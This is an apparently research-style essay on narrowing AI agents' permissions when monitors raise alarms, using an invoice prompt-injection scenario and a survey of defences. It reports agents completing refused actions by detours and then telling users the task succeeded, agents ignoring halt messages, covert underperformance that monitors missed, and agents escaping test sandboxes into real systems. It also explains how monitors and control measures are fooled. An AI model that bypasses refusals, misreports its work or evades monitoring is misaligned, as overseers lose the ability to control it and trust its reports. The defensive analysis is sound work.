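Claude Code's auto mode uses a deployed monitor that reviews proposed actions, and its decisions can change what the agent is allowed to do later. Turning on auto mode first sets aside standing permissions that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as unrestricted command-line access. If the monitor then blocks a call, the system tells the agent about the denial and instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and hands control to a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

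A false alarm usually leads to one retry. At the judge's false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per call, a harmless session would take about 5,000 checked calls on average to reach 20 denials, though false alarms may cluster.

The limit of three denials in a row is less useful against an attack that needs only one successful call. The judge missed 17 per cent of real dangerous actions. If its errors are independent, an agent that attempts three such actions has a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one past the judge before the limit can stop it. The miss rate was lower, at 5.7 per cent, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

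Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work. Business customers who use auto mode also complete about 25 per cent more code changes, but that comparison has the same problem.

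Outside tests found gaps in the judge. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the judge, its overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 per cent in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the judge.

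These results measure the judge or auto mode as a whole, so they don't show whether the denial limit, which takes away the agent's autonomy after repeated denials, prevents harm that blocking individual calls would have missed.

### Switching to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to reduce the agent's capability rather than its permissions. If a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected some false alarms. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

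When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, it is passed to Opus 4.8. This resembles narrowing access, because a false alarm leaves the user with a weaker assistant instead of a refusal. Anthropic reports that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress in its cyberattack evaluations, but in those evaluations it blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and it included no attempts to evade the safeguards. The launch announcement doesn't give the share of flagged requests that were harmless, or how often Opus 4.8 finished the work.

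A later change shows how stronger protection can reduce finished work. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The safety gain from blocking the technique was probably small, because several less capable models found the same software flaws in tests.

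Switching models is a response to misuse by the person making the request. It wouldn't suit email 20, because a weaker model with the same permissions could still submit the payment and might be easier to deceive.

### The missing comparison

| System | What triggers the response | Can an alarm change later permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of Vasudev and colleagues | Predicted failure | No, it undoes an action or adds a warning |
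| AIRGuard | Task authority, a risk label and earlier calls | Partly, as earlier calls can lead to stricter checks |
| RATION | Firm constraints, a tool list and activity counts | Yes, but passing an activity threshold raises it |
| Causal gating | Fixed risk labels and missing authorization | No, it has no live monitor |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A judge's verdict on each call | Yes, after repeated denials |
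| Claude Fable 5 | A classifier's verdict on each request | No, another model answers |

Only auto mode clearly reduces an agent's later authority in response to a live monitor's verdicts, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of that step alone. AIRGuard does something close to this with its record of earlier calls, but its evaluation doesn't separate the record's effect from that of the fixed rules.

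A direct test would run the same agent, monitor and threshold on the same tasks, and change only the response:

- The system ignores alarms.
- It blocks the flagged call and leaves all permissions in place.
- It removes selected permissions for the rest of the task.
- It removes the same permissions at random moments, equally often.
- It withholds those permissions from the start.
- It ends the task at the first alarm.

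Comparing narrowing with blocking would show whether the lasting restriction prevents additional harm. Comparing it with the random version, borrowed from Vasudev and colleagues, would show whether the monitor's timing matters. If withholding the permissions from the start allowed as much finished work with no more harm, the company wouldn't need the monitor for this purpose. The researchers would have to measure successful attacks, losses, finished tasks and delay, including the time people spend releasing drafts.

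Such a test would have to be large. If 6 per cent of attacks succeeded with blocking and 3 per cent with narrowing, each version would need about 750 attacked tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. AIRGuard's benchmarks have 91 and 100 tasks. In one test of Anthropic's recent models, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded even without extra safeguards. Detecting a response that halved this rate would take about 52,000 attacked tasks per version.

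Researchers could use a scripted agent that obeys every hidden instruction, as in the causal gating study, to measure how much harm narrowing prevents once an attacker controls the agent. They would still need real models to measure the lost work, because a script doesn't abandon a correct answer after an interruption or look for another route after a refusal.

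## What happens to half-finished work and to other agents?

An agent can lose a permission while work that depends on it is still under way. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has submitted its first ten payments as a group and drafted 15 more. Only then does a slow monitor raise the alarm over email 20, and the policy decision point withdraws the permission to submit. That leaves 15 drafts waiting, including the one for $9,400, and 15 emails unread. The payment system has confirmed nine of the ten submitted payments, but the call for the tenth timed out.

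The tenth payment needs attention first, because a timeout doesn't show that a payment failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) makes this point about any call that changes something. If a clerk submits the payment again, the supplier may be paid twice. An idempotency key, which is a unique identifier attached to a payment, prevents this because the payment system carries out only one payment per key. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes testing how agent systems handle this kind of retry, and how they handle a permission being withdrawn while a call that needs it is already on its way.

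### Safe stopping points

A safe stopping point is one where every piece of work is either complete or can wait without causing harm. The invoice task has many such points because an unsubmitted draft can wait. Other tasks have fewer. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases could lose access after deleting the old copy but before writing the new one. The company can avoid this by making deletion the last step, or by letting the agent finish a few closing steps before the restriction takes effect.

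*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard "halt" message that allows an agent to take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state. The agent then reports what it has done and why it stopped. An agent under an attacker's influence might decide that submitting one more payment is such a step, so the company should choose the permitted steps in advance and have the enforcement point refuse all others.

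Asking an agent to stop is also unreliable by itself. Munirathinam sent halt messages to agents partway through a server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of trials. Software that ended the agent's run when the message appeared stopped all 120 runs across six models. Newer models may comply more often, but ending the run through software works whether or not the model complies.

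### Staged writes

In a staged write, the agent prepares a change that has no outside effect until a separate step commits it. Payment drafts already work this way. If the agent drafted all 40 payments before submitting any, an alarm during the drafting would come before any money had moved. At three calls per email and two seconds per call, the drafting takes 240 seconds. The first payment would therefore go out about four minutes later than if the agent paid each invoice as it went, which is a minor delay for supplier invoices.

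Staging helps only if the system checks the permission again when it commits the change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested agents that lost their approval to release software after they had prepared the release. One service checked only that the release and its target were unchanged, and it carried out all 12 unapproved releases. A service that also rechecked the approval carried out none.

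The recheck and the write have to be an indivisible operation, or the withdrawal can happen between them. The approval also has to cover the exact change, as Zabolotnii requires.

### Undoing completed steps

A compensating action is a later step that undoes a completed one, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers developed the idea for long transactions, which they split into sequences of small steps, called sagas, in which each step has a matching undo. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to plans written by language models.

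Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car. Their system handles the failure in four steps:

1. It keeps a log of every tool call, with its inputs and result.
2. When a call fails for a reason that may be temporary, it tries the call again.
3. If that doesn't work, it looks for another tool that could do the job.
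4. If there is none, it works backwards through the log and calls the matching undo for each step, using details such as the booking reference. It undoes a step before any earlier step that it relied on.

This procedure suits broken tools better than withdrawn permissions. Looking for another tool makes sense when the booking site is down, but after a refusal it could lead the agent to bypass the restriction. The system also assumes that a tool with no known undo has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplification. If the agent had emailed the ledger to a stranger, the system would find nothing to undo and could report a complete rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* avoids this by classifying actions in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorization for the irreversible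 ones.

Undoing a step needs its own permission. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under strict permissions, requires separate authorization for any compensating action. An agent that can no longer submit payments shouldn't be able to recall them either, so a clerk or a separate program has to hold the permission to recall them.

The company also shouldn't reverse payments automatically after an alarm. The agent submitted its ten payments before it read email 20, so the alarm isn't evidence against them. If reversal were automatic, a false alarm would leave ten suppliers unpaid, and anyone who could trigger an alarm could cause that.

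*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It found none that measured how well a system undoes the effects of tool calls after the authority to make them has lapsed.

### Handing over to a person

A clerk who takes over needs to know the state of each invoice and whether the agent handled it before or after reading the hidden text.

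| Invoices | State | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Paid and confirmed | Nothing |
| 10 | Submitted, no confirmation | Look up the payment before any retry |
| 11–19 | Drafted before the agent read email 20 | Release after the usual check |
| 20 | Drafted from the suspect email | Hold, and call the supplier on a number already on file |
| 21–25 | Drafted after the agent read email 20 | Discard, and have a fresh agent redo them |
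| 26–40 | Not started | Give them to the fresh agent |

The list should come from the payment system's records and the log of tool calls, because the agent's summary may be wrong. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) recorded nine runs in which an agent completed a refused action by another route. Each time, the agent told the user that the task had succeeded and didn't mention the refusal.

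### What to tell the agent

The agent still has work to do after it loses permission to submit, so it needs a message explaining what has changed, such as "Submitting payments is no longer permitted in this task, by any tool. You may still draft payments. Leave the drafts for the payments clerk." The message can leave out the monitor's score and the threshold, which would help an attacker more than the agent.

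Lian and colleagues measured how much the stated reason for a failed tool call affects what an agent does next. In each of 43 scenarios, an agent's first tool call failed, and a second tool could achieve the same result. The researchers varied only the stated reason, presenting the failure as a policy refusal, as a technical fault or without a reason. In the everyday scenarios, the nine models switched to the second tool in 3 to 30 per cent of runs after a refusal and in 17 to 67 per cent after a fault. Every model switched less often after a refusal. When given no reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault.

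An agent that gets no explanation is likely to keep trying. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions like those at a large company. The agents saw these restrictions only as ordinary software errors. The table covers the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest rules.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
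|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents hardly ever gave up. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refused attempts, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent, depending on the model. Much of this persistence was legitimate, since each task had a permitted solution. The accounts-payable agent has no permitted way to submit a payment, so the same persistence would waste time at best.

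Agents often stop when the gate that blocks a request identifies itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents worked behind a gate of this kind, and in all 15 runs of one test, the agent stopped and reported the refusal. In a different test, one agent had seven requests refused before it reported that it needed confirmation.

Telling the agent that it has lost an approval before it acts can also help. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, where the instructions stated the authorization rule, a timely notice that an approval was no longer valid prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

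A refusal is less effective when it suggests another way to finish the job, as software developers' error messages often do. Lian and colleagues found that most models followed such suggestions even when they came with an explicit refusal. In a test of four models, removing the suggestions from refusals cut the share of high-risk refusals that agents got around from 63 to 18 per cent.

The remaining cases disappeared when the software also recorded the refused outcome and blocked every other route to it. Agents still recovered from genuine faults in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent without these defences. The result depends on the software recognizing every route to the refused outcome, which was possible in the test but may not be in a real company. For the accounts-payable agent, the ban should cover any tool that can move money, not only the "submit" button.

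Mentioning an alternative that the company has separately authorized, such as drafting, is still safe. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions named a test area as the fallback, and agents that could no longer release software to customers published it there in 11 of 12 cases.

The refusal also has to stay in the agent's conversation history. Woo and colleagues found that Llama models often failed to stop when the software removed the failed call and replaced it with a note. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it avoided the problem.

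When *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, refuses an action, it can have the agent ask the user or suggest a way to avoid the forbidden resource. It also has a mode in which a language model grants missing permissions until the action succeeds. That mode would undo restrictions imposed in response to risk, so a company that relies on such restrictions has to keep it off.

### When one agent delegates to another

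If the suspect agent has delegated work, other agents may still hold the permissions it has lost. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) presents a design that extends zero trust to chains of agents and addresses this problem by making one agent's access depend on the condition of the others.

Suppose the company splits the invoice work among three agents. Agent A plans the payment run, agent B reads emails and drafts payments, and agent C submits them. Each agent can pass on only permissions it holds:

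- The company lets A read records, draft payments, submit payments and send outside mail.
- A lets B read, draft and submit.
- B lets C read and submit.

C's granted authority is what all three grants have in common, which is reading and submitting. Its effective authority is

granted authority ∩ permissions allowed in this branch ∩ permissions allowed by the agents' current condition.

The branch is the chain of delegated work that C belongs to. The formula follows the subtract-only rule.

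Now B reads email 20 and drafts the fraudulent payment. C has read nothing hostile and its credentials are valid, so a check on C alone would let it submit the draft. In Agent-ZTA, the alarm about B affects the agents on both sides of B. If the company's policy lets C submit only while B is in good condition, C loses permission to submit but can still read. The alarm also travels up to A, which might otherwise act on B's report. The decision point reassesses A's requests that depend on this branch but doesn't treat A itself as compromised, so A can continue to supervise agent D, which handles expense claims on a separate branch.

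A branch can be in normal, restricted or jail mode. In restricted mode, it keeps a set of permissions that the company has chosen. In jail mode, it keeps fewer permissions or none, and never sensitive ones. In one of Khan and Syed's examples, a jailed branch may read approved diagnostic material but may not write, publish to the network or delegate. The ban on delegating prevents a suspect agent from handing its task to a new agent. Jail mode changes only permissions, so isolating the agent's software also requires a sandbox, a closed environment in which the software runs.

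The table adapts Khan and Syed's worked cases to the invoice chain.

| Situation | May C read records? | May C submit payments? |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are in good condition | Yes | Yes |
| B's condition is degraded | Yes | No |
| The record of B's condition is missing or out of date | Yes | No |
| The branch is in jail mode | Approved diagnostic material only | No |
| D's condition is degraded | Yes | Yes |

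When a required record is missing or stale, the system refuses the request. The company has to decide how old a record can be before it counts as stale. Suppose the monitor reports on B every 5 seconds and the limit is 12 seconds. One lost report then has no effect, but two in a row stop payments until the next report arrives. A longer limit would cause fewer interruptions, but C could keep paying for longer based on an outdated record that showed no problem.

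Khan and Syed illustrate their model with worked examples but haven't tested it in the field or in a simulation. They prove that the rules can't expand an agent's authority and that an alarm on one branch doesn't affect unrelated branches. The proofs assume accurate delegation records and an enforcement point that agents can't bypass. The model doesn't detect attacks, cancel calls already under way or reverse completed ones. Khan and Syed acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could make the same decisions given the same information about the delegation chain.

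Anthropic uses a simpler check in Claude Code. When the main agent delegates a task, a classifier checks whether the user wanted it, because the second agent would treat the main agent's instructions as the user's own. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the main agent receives the results with a security warning. In the invoice chain, A would keep all its permissions after a warning about B's work, so the protection would depend on A heeding the warning and on the usual checks of A's calls.

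### What the agent has already written

Taking away an agent's access stops its future calls but doesn't change what it has already written. Suppose B saved a note in the company's shared memory before the alarm, saying the supplier had a new bank account. Next week, another agent with full permissions finds the note. It has no reason to doubt a company record, and its monitor may classify the payment as an ordinary one to a known supplier.

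The claim in the note is no truer than it was in the email, but it now looks more trustworthy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, describes how information gains authority when agents store and reuse it. It also explains that cleaning up is harder than attacking, because a repair has to deal with every copy, summary and file that could influence a later action, while an attacker needs only one. The survey reports little research on this kind of repair.

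Searching for suspicious text is a poor way to find the note, which reads like any other update to a supplier's details. *memorywire* (2026), a standard format for agent memory, includes a recovery test with 30 planted false entries. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both scored 0, and searching for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Recovery worked best with a record of where each entry came from. With such a record, the company could find everything B wrote after reading email 20 and everything other agents derived from it.

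Deletion has to be selective. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested whether agents could remove false memories while keeping legitimate ones. The agents removed the false memory in 86 per cent of cases but kept the legitimate memories intact in only 63 per cent.

Even complete deletion may not correct the work that follows. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), three stored memories contained the same wrong answer. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent gave the wrong answer again. Rerunning the affected steps produced the right answer. Drafts 21 to 25 need redoing for the same reason.

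The company can limit the cleanup by requiring a permission to write to shared memory. An agent at the Restricted level could still draft payments and take notes for its own task, but other agents couldn't read those notes until a clerk checks them.

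## What still protects the system when the monitor is fooled?

Narrowing, handover and cleanup start only when a monitor raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this will try to prevent alarms or trigger false ones. The company then depends on limits that apply whatever the monitor's score.

### Why a measured detection rate fails under attack

A threshold's statistical guarantee covers only future tasks that resemble the calibration set, and an attacker has a strong incentive to send something different. If a monitor detects 70 per cent of the attacks in the company's tests, that figure is an average over the attacks the testers thought of. An attacker who finds one of the missed 30 per cent can reuse it, and the detection rate for that attack is close to zero. An attacker with no inside knowledge can keep trying new kinds of attack, because the chance that at least one gets through rises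 with each attempt, as it does against Claude Code's judge.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past one combination of two model-based defences every time. In the same study, 12 other defences of this kind were about as easy to bypass.

The agent and its monitor may also fail on the same injections, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose 5 per cent of injections redirect the agent and the monitor misses 30 per cent of injections. If the two failures are independent, 1.5 per cent of injections redirect the agent unnoticed. If the monitor misses every injection that redirects the agent, the figure is 5 per cent, the same as with no monitor, even though the monitor still detects 70 per cent of injections overall. The company should therefore measure detection on attacks that succeed against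 its own agent.

The leading AI companies have this problem too. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that an agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring in several ways. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors had mostly missed a model covertly doing worse work on some safety research.

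An attacker can also target the components that act on the score. In its zero trust guidance, NIST warns that a person with access to the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes or disruptive mistakes, and that a compromised policy administrator component could open access that the policy forbids. It recommends logging and auditing every change. Stored traffic and access policies also need protection, because an attacker can use them to identify which accounts are worth compromising.

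NIST considers false positives and false negatives the biggest risk of automated enforcement and recommends regular retuning. It also warns that an attacker might trick a software agent that helps manage access into granting more access. A model that can restore the accounts-payable agent's permissions would be exposed to this attack.

### False alarms provoked on purpose

Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops a stranger from guessing the password, but it also lets the stranger lock the owner out by deliberately typing wrong ones. Similarly, an attacker could deliberately set off a monitor to restrict an agent's legitimate access. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture*, an analyst firm's commentary, notes that people can manipulate the machine-learning models behind risk scores into producing false positives as well as false negatives.

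Anyone who can email the accounts-payable agent can try to raise its risk score. In the earlier cost example, a needless alarm cost $20 if the system only removed payments and outside mail, and $200 if it stopped the task. An attacker who provoked alarms in 5,000 tasks would cost the company $100,000 under the first response and $1 million under the second. The company might then raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, which would help a later, real attack.

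The company can limit this damage with the same handover it uses after email 20, where a clerk holds the suspicious email and a fresh agent handles the rest. The attacker then delays one invoice instead of 20. The company should also keep tasks with provoked alarms out of the calibration set, because their high scores would raise the threshold.

An attacker may also try to overload the monitor so that it produces no score. If a missing score removed every permission, the overload would stop all work, so the company should decide for each permission whether a missing score removes it. Payments should stop, because a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one, but the agent can keep reading the mailbox. NIST recommends running enforcement in several locations so that an attack on one doesn't halt everything, though it says this reduces the risk and doesn't eliminate it.

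### The worst case

Under the subtract-only rule, an attacker who completely controls the score can set the agent's authority anywhere between nothing and the full grant. The company chose the full grant, so it also chose the worst case. With *d* as the detection rate,

average loss per attack = (1 − *d*) × loss under the full grant + *d* × loss after narrowing.

If *d* falls to zero, only the first loss is left. NIST likewise notes that an attacker with valid stolen credentials may still reach whatever the account was allowed to reach.

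For the accounts-payable agent, this loss is larger than the $10,000 limit suggests, because nothing restricts the number of payments. Drafting and submitting a payment takes two calls and four seconds, so an agent under an attacker's control could make 900 payments before an hour-long token expired.

| Fixed limits on the agent | Most that an attacker could take in payments |
|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment, one-hour token | $9,000,000 |
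| The same, with at most 40 payments per task | $400,000 |
| The same, with at most $60,000 per task in total | $60,000 |

Adding a monitor multiplies these figures by the share of attacks it misses. The next table assumes that any alarm comes before the first payment and removes the permission to pay.

| Limits | Average loss if the monitor detects 70% | Loss if it detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
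| 40 payments per task | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| 40 payments and $60,000 in total | $18,000 | $60,000 |

The company loses half as much with the total limit and no working monitor as it does with the monitor and no total limit. The monitor is still worth having because it reduces the average loss from $60,000 to $18,000, but an attacker can remove that benefit by fooling the monitor.

The loss from the leaked ledger has no such limit, because a single email can carry the whole ledger. Only restricting email to a fixed list of recipients, or blocking all outside email, limits that loss.

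A benchmark that counts successful attacks doesn't measure the worst case. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends that evaluations also examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, even if the agent didn't cause them during the test. An agent with no limit on the number of payments may pass every test and still expose the company to a loss of $9 million.

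### Rules based on what the agent has read

Fixed limits can depend on events during the task without using a score. Information-flow control does this by attaching two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter labels. It is untrusted if either piece is, and

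readers of the result = readers of the first piece ∩ readers of the second.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels in a system called FIDES. Before each tool call, ordinary software applies two kinds of rules. The first permits a consequential action only if the agent chose it using only trusted data, and the second permits sending data only to people who may read it.

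In the simplest version, the agent's whole working memory becomes untrusted as soon as it reads something untrusted, and the agent can no longer take consequential actions. Under this rule, as under the similar one David C relays, the accounts-payable agent would be unable to make payments after reading its first email.

FIDES avoids much of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a variable name, such as "email 20", which it can pass to other tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts the information specified by the planner. The planner can still open the variable and read everything in it, but it can then no longer take consequential actions.

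For an invoice, the planner could have the second model extract the supplier's name and the amount, then look up the supplier's bank account in the ledger and pay that account. The hidden text in email 20 never reaches the planner, so it can't add a payment or send out the ledger. The account number would still count as untrusted, because the agent used an untrusted name to look it up. FIDES allows exceptions for answers with few possible values. If the second model may answer only with a name from the company's supplier list, the attacker can at most choose the wrong supplier on that list. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the FIDES evaluation never used this exception.

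CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the two models more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the planner turns the user's request into a short program, which software then runs. The plan therefore can't change in response to what the agent finds. The software also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both at every tool call.

#### What the rules cost in finished work

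Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a much older model than those in use now. Attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against an agent whose calls had to pass FIDES's rules. When text was hidden but the rules weren't enforced, 21 attacks succeeded. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed when no attack was present.

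| Type of task | No rules | Rules, planner reads everything | Rules, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did worst on travel, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it finished 68 per cent of the travel tasks. The banking losses are harder to avoid because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

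FIDES guarantees that the agent won't send secret data to the wrong person, but the agent can still reveal information through its choice of actions. FIDES also doesn't protect against attacks that only change text, such as a hidden instruction that makes a summary come out empty.

Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of human approvals by telling the planner about the rules, so that it could take them into account. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed about 19 human approvals and finished 73 per cent of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 approvals and finished 76 per cent.

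Endorsement works well for a to-do list of ten items, which would otherwise need ten approvals. It would be dangerous for email 20, because a clerk who endorsed the email after looking only at the visible invoice would also mark its hidden text as trusted.

Other successors extend such rules to more kinds of agents. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that persist across requests, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers several agents working together. When a rule blocks a step, *APPA* (2026) searches for a way to continue using only transitions already in the policy.

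### A test in which the attacker controls the model

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the limiting case. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and a single command can start other programs, change files and contact websites. FLOWSH runs each command in an isolated space instead of trying to predict these effects. It records what the command reads and labels the command accordingly. It applies file changes only after the command has finished and passed the rules. Internet requests must pass the rules before they leave, because they can't be taken back.

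FLOWSH also stores a label with each file. If an agent saves a note based on an untrusted email, the note is still labeled untrusted when another agent opens it a week later. This would help with the false note about a supplier's new bank account.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. In the attack tests, once hidden text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. The results therefore don't depend on the model resisting the attack or on anyone detecting it.

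| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs finished | Approvals per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions, no approvals | 51 of 51 | 94% | 0 |
| FLOWSH, no approvals | 0 of 40 | 59% | 0 |
| FLOWSH with approvals | 0 of 45 | 88% | 1.2 |
| Approval for every action that might be unsafe | 0 of 50 | 96% | 6.7 |

In 39 of the 45 attacks with approvals, the first request the approver received concerned the attack itself, so a human approver would not yet have been tired by harmless requests. But the approver in this test was software that never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the extra information would help real people decide correctly.

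Without approvals, the agent finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. The accounts-payable agent reads untrusted email in every task, so all its tasks fall in the second group. Completed tasks also took 17 to 34 per cent longer with FLOWSH.

### Rules that depend on a model's reading of the task

Labels can show that an email is untrusted, but not whether an action fits what the user asked for. Two designs use a language model to interpret the task and leave the decision to fixed rules.

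Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, have a model list the task's purpose, the data it involves, the actions it needs, any conditions and the places where data may go. Software turns the list into a permission graph, in which each step is a point and each flow of data is a line. Labels such as "secret" spread along the lines. Before each action with outside effects, a solver checks rules such as

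not (secret data reaches this step **and** this step sends data over the network).

If the accounts-payable agent tried to email the ledger to a stranger, the solver would detect secret data flowing to an outside address, and the gateway would block the call. FAVA also blocks actions that break no rule if the model classifies the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. The initial reading of the task takes about 19 seconds, and each check after that usually takes less than a millisecond.

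Across 801 cases, FAVA blocked 98.9 per cent of the violations and made the right decision in 90.5 per cent of all cases. The overall figure is misleading because most of the cases were violations.

| Set of cases | Violations blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if everything is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
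| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On the first two sets, which describe tasks in ordinary language, a system that blocked everything would have scored at least as well as FAVA. FAVA did much better on the ActPlane sets, but the recorded runs there came with labelled evidence of the violations. The errors came from the model misreading its input, not from the solver. In one case, an agent had to write an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new harmful content. In another, the model missed a repository's testing requirements, so the solver never received them.

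Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, limit the model to five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call. A fixed list of rules turns the answers into a decision. For the payment to the attacker's account, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Yes |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk |
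| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly |
| Does the user's request justify the details of the call? | No |

The last answer leads to a refusal. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so hidden text can't affect those answers.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model, with the same information, for a direct verdict.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: questions and rules | Direct verdict | Tasks finished under attack: questions and rules | Direct verdict |
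|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 29% | 13% |

The attack rates are so low that the methods probably differ by only a handful of cases. The gain in finished work on Qwen3-235B is more convincing.

The rules also made decisions somewhat more stable, though most requests still got different decisions on different attempts. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 requests 20 times. The full set of answers never changed for only 6 per cent of requests, but different answers often led to the same decision. With the rules, the decision never changed for 42 per cent of requests, compared with 32 per cent for the direct verdict.

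In another test, the model assessed 95 harmful calls alongside text designed to influence its answers. The text lowered the risk rating in 17 per cent of cases, but the rules blocked all 95 calls. With a sample this size, the rules' true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

Ma and colleagues describe their guarantee as architectural rather than semantic, meaning that the same answers always produce the same decision, but the answers may be wrong. In their main example, the user asks for a refund to a named person. The accounts-payable agent would be a harder case because a request to "pay the invoices in these emails" names no suppliers or bank accounts, so the model has less to compare the call with.

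MetaPermit also blocked a lot of useful work when tasks were open-ended. With Qwen3-235B under attack, the share of finished tasks fell from 45 to 9 per cent for shopping and from 69 to 19 per cent for GitHub tasks. CaMeL finished none of the open-ended tasks in the same tests, with either model.

### Containment outside the agent's reach

All these rules fail if the agent can go around the software that enforces them. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares three sets of incidents from 2026 in which agents in security tests reached real systems outside the test:

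- OpenAI's agents broke out of their intended isolation and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Anthropic's models reached real systems because an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.
- Google's Gemini, in a test with unintended internet access, entered the systems of three real organizations with guessed or publicly exposed credentials. Google said that it stopped each time, but only after getting in.

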